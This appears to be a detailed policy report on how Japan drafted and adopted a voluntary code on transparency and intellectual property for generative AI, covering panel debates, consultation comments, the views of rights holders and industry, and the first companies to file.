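The expert panel first met on October 4, 2023. In the panel's founding paper, the Secretariat asked it to examine how generative AI affects intellectual property, and to consider legal rules and other responses, such as technology and ways to pay creators. Mondaq's *The Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters Held The 6th Session* (2024) reports that by March 21, 2024, the panel had met six times and had the outline of an interim report. It discussed the report itself at its seventh meeting, on April 22.

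The panel's main conclusion was that law, technology and contracts should complement each other. A developer could, for instance, use filters to stop infringing output and pay a publisher for well-organised data. At the October 2025 meeting, Ueno explained that a developer might pay even for material that Article 30-4 lets it copy free of charge, because buying and scanning books is laborious and a publisher can supply files ready for analysis. The interim report left voice protection and deepfakes for later.

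The panel did not meet again for eighteen months. Taro Nakahara, a civil law professor at the University of Tokyo, joined when it resumed, and by December it had thirteen members. Toshiya Watanabe chaired it. The other members included the copyright scholars Ueno, Okumura and Tamura, the lawyer Atsushi Okada, and Okazaki, a researcher who builds language models. Fukuda and ABEJA's Yosuke Okada came from AI companies, and Shin spoke for start-ups. Takenaka remarked that most members came from copyright or the content industries, and worried that they might overlook AI's uses in manufacturing.

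### Why the government chose a voluntary code

At the restart on October 24, 2025, the head of the Secretariat said the office was considering something like a guideline to accompany the new AI Promotion Act. The government's intellectual property plan of June 2025 had already called for more disclosure. According to that plan, AI companies disclosed so little that businesses using their products feared lawsuits and hesitated to use AI.

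Okumura wanted the panel to keep those users in mind. Okumura argued that companies would reveal as little as they could if the government presented disclosure mainly as a way for rights holders to gather evidence, and that they would accept it more readily as a way to reassure customers.

The panel discussed a voluntary guideline at its ninth meeting, and the Secretariat presented a full draft at the tenth, on December 12. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第10回）* (2025), record the head of the Secretariat's personal view that doing nothing was not an option, because the public had raised many concerns about copyright when the government consulted on its general AI guidelines. Regulation would have required a new law governing the AI industry, but a code could put the principles of the AI Promotion Act into practice without one.

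Takenaka agreed with this approach, arguing that Japan's market is shrinking and that strict rules on development could discourage American AI companies from working with Japanese manufacturers. Enforcement would also be expensive, and Takenaka doubted that Japan could match the EU's enforcement.

Fukui liked much of the draft but thought it was voluntary in two ways, since a company could decline to accept it, or accept it and then explain instead of complying. Fukui thought Japanese companies would probably follow it anyway but the large foreign platforms would not. Fukui believed companies follow a code when there is a legal risk or a reward behind it, and therefore wanted minimum legal duties under copyright law to be transparent and respect robots.txt.

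Atsushi Okada thought the code would be useful even if many companies ignored it, because a public record of who complied, who explained and who did neither could help justify a law later. This is a good argument for starting with a code, but the Secretariat's list records only the companies that file, so somebody else would have to track the rest.

### The draft of December 12

The first draft covered all kinds of AI. Under its version of Principle 2, people who were in legal proceedings or preparing for them could ask for details of any item in the outline except those about the model, and for the company's opinion on their request. The illustrator with the fox drawing could have asked when the developer's crawler was collecting pages, how long the developer kept its logs and what it thought of the complaint. In one of the draft's examples, a newspaper finds that an AI system reproduces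 an article from behind its paywall, and asks what the crawlers are called and whether they respect paywalls.

Yosuke Okada told the panel that companies would find it quite difficult to comply with the draft as written. Fukuda gave the example of a ten-person start-up, whose other work would be delayed if it had to assign two people to disclosure requests. Okazaki pointed out that many AI systems, such as the ones banks use to manage risk, have no crawler to report on.

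Members also found a gap between Principles 2 and 3. A rights holder who couldn't meet the conditions of Principle 2 could use the company's system to generate something similar to their own work and then ask as a user under Principle 3. The draft did not require users to limit what they did with the answer.

The draft suggested that companies could prevent abuse by accepting only five items per request and one request a week from the same person. The Secretariat had included the figures to make the rule easier to understand. Atsushi Okada thought they could mislead both sides, because someone with many copied works might have good reason to ask about a sixth, while someone within the limit could still be abusing the system. Tamura suggested referring to a reasonable number and a reasonable period instead.

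Nobody on the panel opposed a consultation. The members left the revisions to Watanabe, who asked the Secretariat to explain them individually to those who had raised concerns.

### Two weeks of cuts

The consultation draft followed on December 26. The Secretariat had limited it to generative AI and reduced Principle 2 to a single question, whether the data contain a given web address or similar pointer. A provider that can't answer would name the model's developer. The Secretariat had also removed the company's opinion and the newspaper example.

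Several other revisions closely followed the panel's objections. The Secretariat replaced the figures for requests with wording like Tamura's. It also required users to promise not to use answers under Principle 3 in legal proceedings, which closed the gap between the two principles. After Okumura said that no technology can prevent infringing output entirely, the Secretariat required companies to take technical measures against it only "as far as possible".

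The Secretariat had good reasons for some of these cuts, since a start-up can answer a yes-or-no question much more easily than a request for details and an opinion. But the new Principle 2 also dropped questions that a company could answer with little effort, such as which crawler visited a particular newspaper. Rights holders now have to rely on the general outline for that information.

### 2,161 submissions

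The consultation ran from December 26, 2025 to January 26, 2026. The Secretariat received 2,161 submissions, and 99 companies and organisations took part, according to its summary of the comments. Some people and organisations sent more than one submission, so there were fewer participants than submissions. The comments ranged from calls for penalties to calls for dropping Principles 2 and 3. The summary gives no count for each view, so it doesn't show which was most common.

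The Secretariat's summary is dated April 21, 2026, and the panel held hearings that month. BSA, the software industry group, and others explained their proposals to the panel. The Secretariat then presented another draft on August 18.

The table compares the four versions. The last column follows the Cabinet Office's provisional English translation.

| | December 12 | December 26 | August 18 | Adopted August 25 |
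|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI | Generative AI | Generative AI, with more exclusions | As on August 18 |
| EU AI Act cited as a model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Main answer under Principle 2 | Details and an opinion | Whether an address is in the data | As on December 26 | As on December 26 |
| Example limits on requests | Five items, once a week | No figures | No figures | No figures |
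| Says it is not legally binding | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information companies need not reveal | Any of their own, including trade secrets | As on December 12 | Trade secrets, safety and security | As on August 18 |
| Technical impossibility accepted as an explanation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Open-source exception | Yes | Yes, slightly narrower | Deleted | None |
| RAG data in the outline | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included | Included |
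| Government incentives | Hoped for | Hoped for | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Definition of "program" | Principle 3 | Principle 3 | Principles 2 and 3 | None |

### How the August draft helped companies

The narrower scope probably gave businesses the most relief. The December drafts already excluded systems built on one company's data for that company's own use. In the August 18 draft, the Secretariat added exclusions for most contractors, researchers who offer nothing to the public, systems shared within a corporate group and some low-risk industry systems. The Cabinet Office's minutes record a reason only for the low-risk exclusion, which the Secretariat based on needs it had heard about from others. BSA welcomed the changes and said they greatly narrowed the range of businesses covered.

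The Secretariat also added technical impossibility as a recognised reason for declining disclosure requests, provided the company can show it. Some commenters had wanted the government to accept excessive workload too, but the Secretariat didn't add that. The minutes don't record why it added technical impossibility, but it also inserted a sentence acknowledging that some companies may be unable to do everything the two principles call for.

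In the outline, companies no longer have to describe a model's parameter settings, "including the reasoning process and grounds for decisions". This requirement could have been very hard to meet, because even the developer of a large model can't fully explain how its billions of parameters produce an answer. The Secretariat told the panel only that it had slightly revised the list.

The August draft's protection for security information adds less than it appears to, because the December drafts did not require companies to disclose any information of their own, "including but not limited to" trade secrets, which would already have covered security. Officials presented the protection as an addition, and the August draft is the first to name safety and security. Its wording gives companies a clearer reason to cite, and the Secretariat repeated it under each principle, but it protects a shorter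 list of information than the December wording did.

The statement that the Code is not legally binding had little effect, since neither December draft contained a penalty. But it gave the Secretariat a reason to relax the yearly review, which companies now carry out "as a general rule".

### The missing EU reference

Both December drafts cited Japan's corporate governance codes and the transparency and copyright measures in the EU's AI Act as models for the Code. The Secretariat deleted the reference to the EU in August. It explained that many commenters had compared the Code with the EU measures, and that it wanted to avoid misunderstandings because the Code is only soft law.

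One commenter praised the draft for aligning with the EU, while another complained that parts of it were stricter than the AI Act. Yosuke Okada had made the same complaint in December and predicted that foreign companies would ignore anything that went beyond EU rules. The head of the Secretariat had replied that the Japanese draft was narrower and more reasonable, and that companies that had signed up to the EU's rules shouldn't find it hard to follow.

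The Secretariat deleted the reference but kept the provisions on crawlers, robots.txt and copyright policies, so companies have no less work to do. It also added that future work is expected to take international alignment into account. A company can no longer cite the Code's opening paragraph to argue that EU compliance should be enough.

### Changes that added work

The December drafts contained an exception for companies that train models and use open-source software. If such a company found it difficult either to disclose an item or to explain why it couldn't, it could instead state that it used open-source software and give details of the licence. In the consultation draft, the Secretariat specified that the difficulty had to result from using that software.

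Shin had welcomed the exception as a help to start-ups, but it was also a potential loophole. A company that downloaded an open image model and trained it further on 10,000 drawings from the web might have cited the original model's licence instead of describing the drawings, even though the licence contained no information about them. One commenter raised almost exactly this case.

The Secretariat deleted the exception because many commenters, both businesses and rights holders, had questioned it. The company in the example must now disclose its additional data or explain why it doesn't. This is more work, but it is reasonable because the company chose the drawings itself. If it doesn't know what the original model was trained on, it can give that as its explanation.

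The Secretariat's slight revisions to the list also added data used for RAG to the outline. At least one commenter had asked for this addition, which could matter a lot to newspapers.

Some companies may also regret the removal of the sentence about incentives. In December, the Secretariat wrote that it hoped the government would assess companies' efforts and reward them in its programmes. Fukuda wanted public procurement to take disclosure into account, while a commenter feared that small companies would lose out when the government selected companies for projects. The sentence was gone by August, and the Secretariat didn't mention its removal when going through the changes. Ministries can still create incentives, but the Code no longer encourages them to.

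Finally, the Secretariat rewrote the clause on future changes. Under the December version, the government was to revise the Code if necessary, whereas under the August version it is to take appropriate measures, "including" revision. The new clause leaves room for legislation, as Taro Nakahara had asked in December.

### The final week

The August 18 meeting lasted an hour, and five of the thirteen members were absent, including Fukui, who had argued most strongly for legal duties. The members who attended endorsed the draft's direction and again left the final wording to Watanabe.

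Tamura asked why the draft defined "program" but not "animation" or "computer game". The Secretariat had taken the definition from a 2004 law on content. It required a set of instructions that produces a result. Tamura suggested that a program with a bug might not meet this definition but could still infringe someone's rights. The Secretariat said it could consider removing the definition, since soft law doesn't need the precision of a statute.

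The Cabinet Office's English version no longer includes the definition in Principle 2 or Principle 3. A translator could have left it out, but its absence from both fits the chair's instruction to correct the wording. If a developer copied someone's faulty program, that person can now rely on the ordinary meaning of the word.

The footnotes on what people may ask about also changed, though the English wording is still hard to follow. The Secretariat arranged the passages on fees the same way under both principles, as it had promised.

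The note about companies facing legal proceedings also reappears under Principle 3 in the English version. The consultation draft had included it there, so the Secretariat may have restored the old text while matching the two passages. Only the official Japanese text can show whether this was deliberate. The National Diet Library lists that text at 14 pages, the same length as the August draft, which suggests the last edits were small.

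The government adopted the Code on August 25. A week earlier, the head of the Secretariat had told the panel that it was considering applying the Code from around autumn. Filing opened on October 26.

### What survived

The basic design hardly changed from the first draft to the last. Every version sets out three principles, covers foreign companies, and lets companies comply or explain. In each, the Secretariat publishes a list without reviewing what companies write. The Secretariat also kept the rules against weak excuses.

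The Secretariat also kept most of the measures to protect intellectual property. Commenters had asked it to delete the items on training logs, watermarks and published copyright policies, and one had asked it to let companies keep their crawlers' names private. All four measures are still in the Code. By August, Yosuke Okada, one of the draft's sharpest critics in December, called the Code very positive overall and easier for AI companies to follow.

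## What do creators and publishers say about it?

All the rights holders' organisations that spoke at the government's hearings in April 2026 supported having a Code and wanted it to go further than the December draft. Individual commenters were often angrier, and some thought only compulsion would help.

### Newspapers

The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association has campaigned for the protection of news content since May 2023, according to its slides for the expert panel. Its *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (2025) called technical measures like robots.txt "an extremely effective aid" for refusing unauthorised training. But at the panel's hearing on April 21, 2026, the association's representatives said that some crawlers ignore robots.txt, some operators keep their crawlers' names secret and others get the articles through another company, according to the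 Cabinet Office's minutes, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第11回）* (2026).

The association is particularly worried about "zero-click search", in which people read an AI-written answer and never visit the newspaper's website. In comments to the government in November 2025, it warned that losing the income from website visits would leave less money for reporting, and it called new legislation urgent. It still backed the Code as a step forward.

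Its representatives thought more disclosure would help newspapers decide which companies were worth investigating. The newspapers suing Perplexity had spent a lot of time and staff on gathering evidence before they went to court, and they suspected other companies they hadn't investigated. An outline that names a company's crawlers could help even if the company refuses every disclosure request.

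The association also responded to the complaint that requests would cost AI companies too much. It said that making requests costs rights holders money too, so they are unlikely to ask about everything.

### Anime, manga and other content

The Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), which represents Japanese content companies, had been in talks with OpenAI about its video generator Sora 2. At the same hearing, CODA compared its dealings with American AI developers to a Little League team playing a Major League one. It said that when it tested generative AI earlier, typing "Doraemon", the name of a famous cartoon cat, produced nothing, but by rewording the prompt it could get as many pictures of the character as it liked.

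CODA wanted the government to help it put pressure on foreign companies, but in its written opinion it preferred to see the Code work in practice before turning to regulation or penalties. It also asked that companies check for the work itself, using the web address only to identify it. This matters a lot for anime, because fans may post the same clip on many different pages.

CODA wanted foreign companies to understand that training is illegal if one of its purposes is enjoyment of the works. Ueno, the copyright scholar on the panel, pointed out that this is a reading of Japanese law, which may not apply to training done abroad. The newspaper association agreed that foreign developers were often unsure whether Japanese law bound them, and said that some had never heard of the General Understanding.

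### Book and magazine publishers

Three associations of book, magazine and digital publishers spoke together on April 23. According to the minutes, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第12回）* (2026), they accepted that AI has to learn from existing works, as people do. But AI learns without human limits of time and memory, and they feared that its output would displace the works it learned from, so that nobody could afford to make new ones. They therefore wanted developers to train only on licensed works.

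In their slides, they also asked for strong output filters and for limits on features that let users train a model further on a few pictures to imitate a particular artist. They wanted developers to publish how they check their data for pirated copies, which would reveal more than a promise to avoid pirate sites.

Some AI companies had argued that Principles 2 and 3 were unnecessary because Japan had seen no serious disputes. The publishers replied that many rights holders give up because a lawsuit is too heavy a burden for one person. That is plausible, although they gave no figures.

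The publishers also wanted AI companies to share liability with users for infringing output, since in their view a generator helps the user infringe. Eleven AI start-ups, including ABEJA, took the opposite view in a joint opinion presented the same day. ABEJA's lawyer compared a generator to a photocopier, whose maker nobody blames for what people copy.

The photocopier comparison is weak because a photocopier needs an original, while a model can draw a famous character from a typed description. Tamura had explained two days earlier that a model can do this because it learns from many pictures of the character, though a single picture of Doraemon, for example, contributes very little. The General Understanding takes a position between the two, under which users are normally liable but companies can be too.

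### Commercial broadcasters

The Japan Commercial Broadcasters Association was also worried about zero-click search, because its members earn most of their money from advertising. It also raised concerns about deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or recordings. After an earthquake in western Japan, someone posted a fake video of the ground splitting open at the Tottori sand dunes, and broadcasters and the prefecture had to warn the public. The association therefore wanted AI companies to label their output as AI-generated and remove infringing output, especially from sites they run themselves.

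It also told the panel that people illegally upload large numbers of its members' programmes to major platforms and social networks, as well as to pirate sites. This exposes a gap in the Code, because a developer could avoid every known pirate site and still collect pirated programmes from a popular video platform.

One of the association's premises goes further than Japanese law. The association says in its slides that developers must not use works without permission to build a system whose output people may enjoy. Under Article 30-4, the legality of copying depends on whether the developer copied the works for someone to enjoy them. A developer can therefore lawfully train a model on thousands of dramas, even if the model then generates a new one that people enjoy.

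### The record industry

The Recording Industry Association of Japan (RIAJ) asked the government to specify how and how often companies should record their training data, and how long they should keep the records. It wanted the Code to cover interests beyond copyright, such as a performer's control over the commercial use of their name and likeness. It also worried that the protection for trade secrets could make the principles meaningless if each company decides privately what counts as a secret.

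RIAJ also presented the views of IFPI, the international record industry body, whose demands were the most detailed at the hearings. IFPI wanted companies to disclose the artist, title and ISRC of each recording, along with where and when they obtained it. With the ISRC, a standard code that identifies a particular recording, a record company could ask about a song without having to find every page that hosts a copy.

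IFPI also wanted rights holders to get complete records of the training data in which they have a legitimate interest, with no fees or limits on the number of requests. A request would then be close to an audit, rather than a brief question about a web address.

### What the public comments add

The Secretariat published a selection of the consultation comments, but it shortened them and left out the names, so readers can't tell which came from working artists. Some commenters welcomed the Code, including one who called disclosure a good deterrent. Others described harm that the organisations hardly mentioned. One wrote that many creators had closed their social media accounts or deleted their posts to keep their work out of training data. Another said that people were generating close imitations of particular illustrators' work to damage those illustrators' reputations, and that there are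 limits to what an individual can do by hiring a lawyer.

Several commenters wanted the Code to be mandatory or to carry penalties. One proposed that the government block an AI service until its developer adequately explains why it doesn't follow a principle. The same commenter wanted companies to use the yearly review to move towards compliance, and not just keep explaining why they don't comply.

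Some commenters also made more modest proposals. One wanted performers to get a yes-or-no answer on whether a system had learned from their work, and an independent body to handle such questions outside the courts. This could help a voice actor who suspects that their recordings were used but can't afford to prepare a lawsuit. Another suggested that a company offering a model for a particular art style should state whether the rights holders had agreed.

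### Reactions in August and September

*Shimbun Akahata*, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, attacked the revised draft on August 20, five days before the government adopted it. Its article, *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026), called the draft a gutted regulation that strongly reflected what businesses wanted and left rights holders behind, and pointed out that it had no legal force or penalties. The Secretariat had made the Code easier for companies, but no earlier draft contained penalties, and the Secretariat had just deleted the open-source exception.

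On September 1, after the code was adopted, Amber V reported for a games news site that many Japanese users were happy to see an effort to prevent infringement. Others doubted that businesses, especially large foreign ones, would follow a code without penalties. The article's subheading says the Japanese public "is skeptical", but the text calls reactions "varied" and cites no survey, so the article is weak evidence of what most people think.

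### How officials and panel members replied

The most common objection is that nobody has to follow the Code. In their slides, the broadcasters asked for measures such as naming companies and imposing penalties to make foreign businesses comply, and RIAJ thought legal duties might be needed if the Code proved ineffective. At the panel's August 18 meeting, Okumura gave perhaps the best defence of starting with a voluntary code. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Okumura argued that neither side yet knows what information to ask for or provide, and that the Code gives them a reference point for discussing it. This is a good reason to begin without penalties, but it doesn't help a rights holder whose letters go unanswered.

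In April, Tamura had suggested a compromise in which the government would consider the quality of a company's explanation when it publishes the list, and not treat the company as complying if its explanation was unreasonable. That would have put some pressure on companies without a new law, but somebody would have had to judge the explanations, and the Secretariat chose not to.

Rights holders also object that the disclosures contain too little detail. Atsushi Okada asked RIAJ whether any AI company abroad discloses as much as IFPI wanted. RIAJ replied that some very large internet companies routinely do, but it didn't want to name them. It added that the music industry has partnerships with such companies as well as disputes. The companies may therefore be sharing the information with business partners under contract, which wouldn't show that they could easily publish it.

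A third complaint is that requesting information from developers is too hard. One commenter said that rights holders need the information before they start legal proceedings, and another asked why victims should have to do the work at all. The newspaper association wanted "preparing" legal proceedings to include merely considering them. Tamura offered two partial answers. First, Japanese courts already infer copying from a close resemblance, so an artist whose picture is nearly identical to the output may not need a detailed answer from the developer. This does little for an artist whose work resembles the output only fairly closely. Second, Tamura asked whether companies could turn away people who clearly don't own the work, without examining everyone's ownership closely. ABEJA's lawyer replied that a conscientious company would still want evidence.

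The Code does not give creators a right to refuse training on their work or a right to payment. In August, the Secretariat told the panel that it hopes for a system that includes paying rights holders, and that disclosure should lead to dialogue and better understanding. The newspaper association also hoped that more openness would lead to contracts, which could save both sides money.

This hope is more realistic for RAG than for training. The publishers' slides summarised a March 2026 report by Britain's Publishers Association, which describes RAG licences as a growing business because publishers can measure use and charge for it. In Japan, a service also needs permission to reproduce more than a minor part of an article. A developer doesn't need permission for training covered by Article 30-4, so it has less reason to pay, even after a friendly conversation.

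### What rights holders asked for and what they got

The adopted Code meets some of the smaller requests, but not the largest ones:

| Request | Who made it | What the adopted Code does |
|---|---|---|
| Include data used for RAG | Newspapers | Includes the types of data in the outline |
| Don't let open-source software excuse a lack of data disclosure | IFPI | Contains no open-source exception |
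| Protect interests beyond copyright | RIAJ | Lets people ask under Principle 2 to protect other legal interests |
| Publish measures against infringing output | Broadcasters | Asks for the status of each measure, which can be one line |
| Set rules for training records | RIAJ | Asks companies to keep logs for "a certain period of time" |
| Read "preparing" proceedings broadly | Newspapers | Leaves the word undefined |
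| Ban fees and limits on requests | IFPI | Allows both, but warns against discouraging people |
| Answer questions about a work, not just an address | Newspapers, CODA | Generally excludes such questions |
| List recordings, sources and dates | IFPI | Asks only for general information |
| Train only under licence | Book and magazine publishers | Doesn't require it |
| Penalise foreign companies that don't comply | Broadcasters | Contains no penalties |

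The book publishers are also preparing for deals that the Code doesn't require. They told the panel that their association had set up a working group to draft AI clauses for its model contract between authors and publishers, and to work out how publishers should approach supplying books to AI companies. It is also considering how to pass some of the money from these deals on to authors.

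## What have AI companies said and disclosed?

Industry groups generally accepted the idea of transparency but told the government that the draft Code called for too much technical detail, duplicated other reports and had no clear legal basis. They objected most to answering questions about individual web addresses. When filing opened on October 26, 2026, Google and ABEJA accepted the Code but declined to answer those questions. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that builds Japanese language models, promised to answer them within limits.

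Most of the objections come from the consultation that ended in January 2026, so they concern a broader draft than the one the government adopted. Some of the largest AI companies belong to associations that commented, such as BSA, which lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as members. In its comments, the US-based Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) called transparency about training data a legitimate goal.

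### Trade secrets and architecture

The Japan Internet Providers Association objected to disclosing architecture, the training process and the way a company divides up a system, arguing that even an outline would help competitors imitate them. The Japan Association of New Economy wanted the Secretariat to delete architecture, the training process and the names of crawlers from the list, fearing that attackers could use crawler names to look for weak points. That fear is hard to accept, because a crawler normally sends its name to every site it visits.

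The New Economy association had a better point about online services that combine several models and replace them at short notice. A customer-service app might use one model to sort messages, another to write replies and a third to check them. If the company had to disclose all three, rivals could copy a combination that took months to find, and the company would have to update its disclosure whenever it changed a model. The association proposed covering only the main models. That would save a lot of work, but someone whose drawing resembled the output of a minor model would learn nothing about that model.

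The internet providers also considered the name of a company's supplier a secret. A rival developer could use the outlines to find out whose model each app uses and make the operators a better offer, so the companies that disclosed the most would suffer the most. This could well happen, but rights holders need the same information, and the adopted Code still lists the model's name as an item to disclose.

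The New Economy association doubted that technical details would help creators. It argued that rights holders want to know whether a developer used their work, and want systems not to produce infringing output. A description of a model's architecture helps with neither. The association was right about that, but it also wanted companies to be free to refuse questions about web addresses, and those questions are the closest the Code comes to letting rights holders find out whether a developer used their work.

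The electronics industry body JEITA took part in the expert panel's hearing on April 23, but its paper went only to panel members, according to the minutes, so the public evidence of its position is second-hand. On August 18, Takenaka mentioned worries about physical AI from two bodies, JEITA and the Japan Intellectual Property Association. The same remarks also covered trade secrets, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes.

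### Cost

The New Economy association expected disclosure requests to take up an enormous amount of staff time. It asked for a phased start or simpler procedures for start-ups, which could otherwise lose the speed they depend on.

The association also gave the example of an advertising campaign with a website that runs for a few weeks and turns visitors' photographs into AI pictures. It asked whether the advertiser would count as a generative AI provider, and argued that yearly reviews and long-term logs would be excessive for such a site. A yearly review does make little sense for a site that closes after a month, but the site could still produce a picture that infringes someone's rights, and that person might notice only after the site had closed.

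Many providers use a model through another company's API and can't see what the developer trained it on. The association therefore wanted the Code to exempt providers from the items on training data, or at least let them refer to the developer's own disclosure. This is reasonable as long as the developer has disclosed something.

In a joint opinion, ABEJA and ten other companies objected that the draft Code would cover ordinary businesses that use a chatbot on their website to answer visitors' questions. A company whose business has nothing to do with AI would have to publish an explanation of its generative AI. They suggested applying the Code to companies that offer AI on the market, rather than to those that offer it to the public. A hotel with a chatbot doesn't sell AI, so their test would presumably exclude it. The Secretariat kept the word "public" and added exclusions instead. The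 adopted Code excludes some chatbots that a company offers only to its own customers, but it may still cover the hotel's chatbot if anyone can use it.

### Duplicate reports and the legal basis

The New Economy association argued that putting disclosures in listed companies' existing governance and securities reports would also make the information easier to find and compare. This could work for disclosures about accountability and internal responsibility, which those reports cover in some form. It would work less well for a foreign developer that isn't listed in Japan, or for an illustrator looking up a crawler's name, who would have to search a long report written for investors.

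The association also proposed relying on the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative launched under Japan's presidency in 2023. Companies can use its reporting framework to describe how they manage AI risks. ABEJA did this in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), eleven months before it filed under the Code. Such a report may overlap with the Code's items on safeguards and responsibility, but it begins with how the company defines and classifies AI risks. A website owner who wants to block a crawler needs more specific information.

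The association's best evidence on this point was a resolution attached to the AI Promotion Act. The resolution asked the government to avoid excessive burdens and disclosure, and to reduce duplicate reporting for companies that report under the Hiroshima framework. In the association's view, the Code contradicts this resolution. Such resolutions don't bind the government, and the passage on duplication concerns reporting duties under existing Japanese law, whereas the Code creates no duty. Still, the government has a weaker case for a separate set of disclosures if companies can show that they already publish the same information elsewhere.

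BSA stressed that neither the Copyright Act nor any other Japanese rule requires developers to disclose how they trained a model. It argued that companies that obey the law should be able to expect no further demands, and that a public list combined with government rewards could make a voluntary code mandatory in practice. The New Economy association raised a similar concern about investors. Glass Lewis, a US firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, had begun to include AI governance in its guidelines, so the association feared that people would treat a company outside the Code as acting in bad faith.

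These groups described the pressure accurately, but the drafters intended it. A code with no penalties and no effect on reputation would give companies little reason to change. The associations had a fairer complaint on behalf of companies with good reasons not to disclose something, such as a confidentiality agreement with a supplier. The Secretariat responded in August by asking people not to criticise a company immediately for leaving an item out.

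### Questions about web addresses

BSA wanted the Secretariat to delete Principles 2 and 3. It argued that a model learns patterns from its training data and doesn't store or retrieve copies, so nobody can trace a particular picture back to one web address. It said that if an output resembles an existing work, the more likely cause is something that recurs throughout the data, such as a famous character. BSA concluded that training data is technically and legally irrelevant to infringement, and that courts should examine the output.

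The legal part of this argument conflicts with the General Understanding, under which a work's presence in the training data can lead a court to presume reliance. BSA also listed factors a court should consider, including how similar the two works are and whether there is evidence of independent creation. For an AI-generated picture, that evidence may depend on what the developer trained the model on. BSA's argument is stronger for Doraemon, whose picture appears on a great many pages, than for a little-known drawing of a fox that appears on one or two.

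BSA made a stronger case on security. Cybersecurity companies train web filters on huge numbers of site addresses, including malicious ones. If such a company had to confirm that an address was in its data, a criminal could learn that the filter might recognise the site and move to a new one. BSA wanted disclosure in these cases only under a court order or a similarly strict standard. The adopted Code doesn't go that far, but it lets companies decline to disclose sensitive security information.

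The internet providers based their warning on experience. People can ask an internet company to identify an anonymous user who has violated their rights. According to the association, some agencies encourage people to expect easy money and then send providers large numbers of these requests, which overwhelm support and legal departments. The association expected the same to happen to AI companies, because copyright arises without registration and almost anyone can claim it in something, even a haiku.

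The association also described how a rival might exploit disclosure requests. In one scenario, a developer recruits a sham copyright owner to extract a competitor's architecture. That scenario doesn't fit the consultation draft, which had already reduced Principle 2 to a question about web addresses. In another, a rich company uses several sham owners to send a start-up so many requests that it has no time for research. This is more plausible, and the Code's fees and limits offer some protection against it.

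The New Economy association also warned of "fishing expeditions", in which people ask for information without a real claim, and said a pledge not to misuse an answer couldn't undo a leak. But it expected few rights holders to use the procedure, since they would first have to find a resemblance and prepare a lawsuit. It thought companies would still have to pay staff to handle these rare requests. Neither prediction has any evidence yet, because there are no published figures on how many requests companies have received.

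### BSA's response to the revised draft

BSA sent the government another opinion on August 20, two days after the Secretariat presented the revised draft. Besides the narrower scope, it welcomed the statement that the Code isn't legally binding and the protection for trade secrets and security information. It saw the draft as moving towards situations that pose a real risk to intellectual property. It then repeated its request to delete Principles 2 and 3, and added several others:

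- **Training:** BSA wanted the Code to state that Article 30-4 permits training, or at least to drop "including development and training" from the measure on not infringing others' rights. It feared that people would otherwise think lawful training was infringement.
- **Refusals:** It found it unclear what "necessary grounds" a company must give to show that disclosure is technically impossible.
- **Chatbots:** It wanted the exclusion for a company's own customers to cover prospective customers too. Its examples were a city hall whose chatbot also serves people thinking of moving there, and a hospital whose chatbot also serves patients' families.
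- **Watermarks:** It wanted companies to mark output "to the extent reasonably practicable" instead of "as far as possible", because no widely recognised international standard existed yet.
- **Reviews:** It wanted companies to review their intellectual property principles and lines of responsibility about every five years, instead of every year.

The request about refusals was sensible because nobody rules on whether a company's grounds for refusing are good enough. The request about chatbots addressed a real gap, but BSA's wording could have created a larger one, because almost anyone who visits a company's website could count as a prospective customer. Five years also seems too long between reviews. Principles change more slowly than models, but a company could start selling a new kind of system in that time.

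BSA also urged the government to slow down. It cited the failure of AB 412, a California bill on requests about training data, and said nobody had properly analysed how the Code might affect Japan's economy. The government adopted the Code five days later and kept Principles 2 and 3, the yearly review and the reference to training.

### Public contracts and stock listings

Companies disagreed about the December drafts' suggestion that the government reward those that follow the Code. BSA warned that using the Code in public procurement could conflict with Japan's commitments under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, because the Code has no clear legal basis. The New Economy association, by contrast, called the draft's wording too weak and asked whether companies that complied would get better scores in government tenders or a certification mark. Without such rewards, it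 said, smaller companies would bear the cost of complying without seeing a benefit.

On August 18, Yosuke Okada asked that the Code not become a burden in public tenders or stock-exchange listing reviews. Okada is ABEJA's representative director and chief executive (ABEJA, *NEDOが公募した「ポスト5G情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業 領域特化生成AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」に、当社提案が採択*, 2026). The Secretariat had already dropped the sentence about rewards before he made the request.

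According to the same notice, Okada's company, ABEJA, is listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange's Growth Market, and a government research agency had just selected it for the fourth time in a row for a programme to develop generative AI. Okada therefore knew how a new condition might affect a company like his, but he also had an interest in avoiding one.

### The first five filers

According to Akinai, the Secretariat's list, updated on October 27, shows that five businesses filed on the first day: ABEJA, Google, Truth-Science, By My Side Labs and SB Intuitions. Google is by far the largest.

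That list did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Meta. It also did not include NTT, Japan's largest telecommunications group, or Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, which both develop their own language models. Other companies may have joined since, and the Secretariat warned that a filing can take time to appear.

A list from the second day of filing is weak evidence of how many companies will eventually take part, and it doesn't show why any company was missing. A company might still have been preparing its page, thought the Code didn't cover it, or decided not to file. OpenAI and Microsoft belong to BSA, but BSA's objections to the draft don't explain the two companies' absence, since ABEJA also objected and still filed on the first day.

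### What three of them disclosed

The table is based on Akinai's account of the disclosures by Google, ABEJA and SB Intuitions, except for the details of SB Intuitions' crawlers, which come from *Our Crawlers*, a page on the company's website.

| | Google | ABEJA | SB Intuitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The foundation models and services it offers to the public in Japan | Akinai names none | The Sarashina3 series and others |
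| Data described | Akinai gives no details | Says that some of its training datasets are public | Akinai gives no details |
| Crawlers named | Publishes a list of its crawlers | Akinai names none | SBIntuitionsBot and SBIntuitions-SearchBot |
| Principle 1 | Publishes an outline | Publishes a disclosure page | Publishes a disclosure page |
| Principle 2, legal claims | Declines | Declines | Answers within limits |
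| Principle 3, users' questions | Declines | Declines | Answers within limits |

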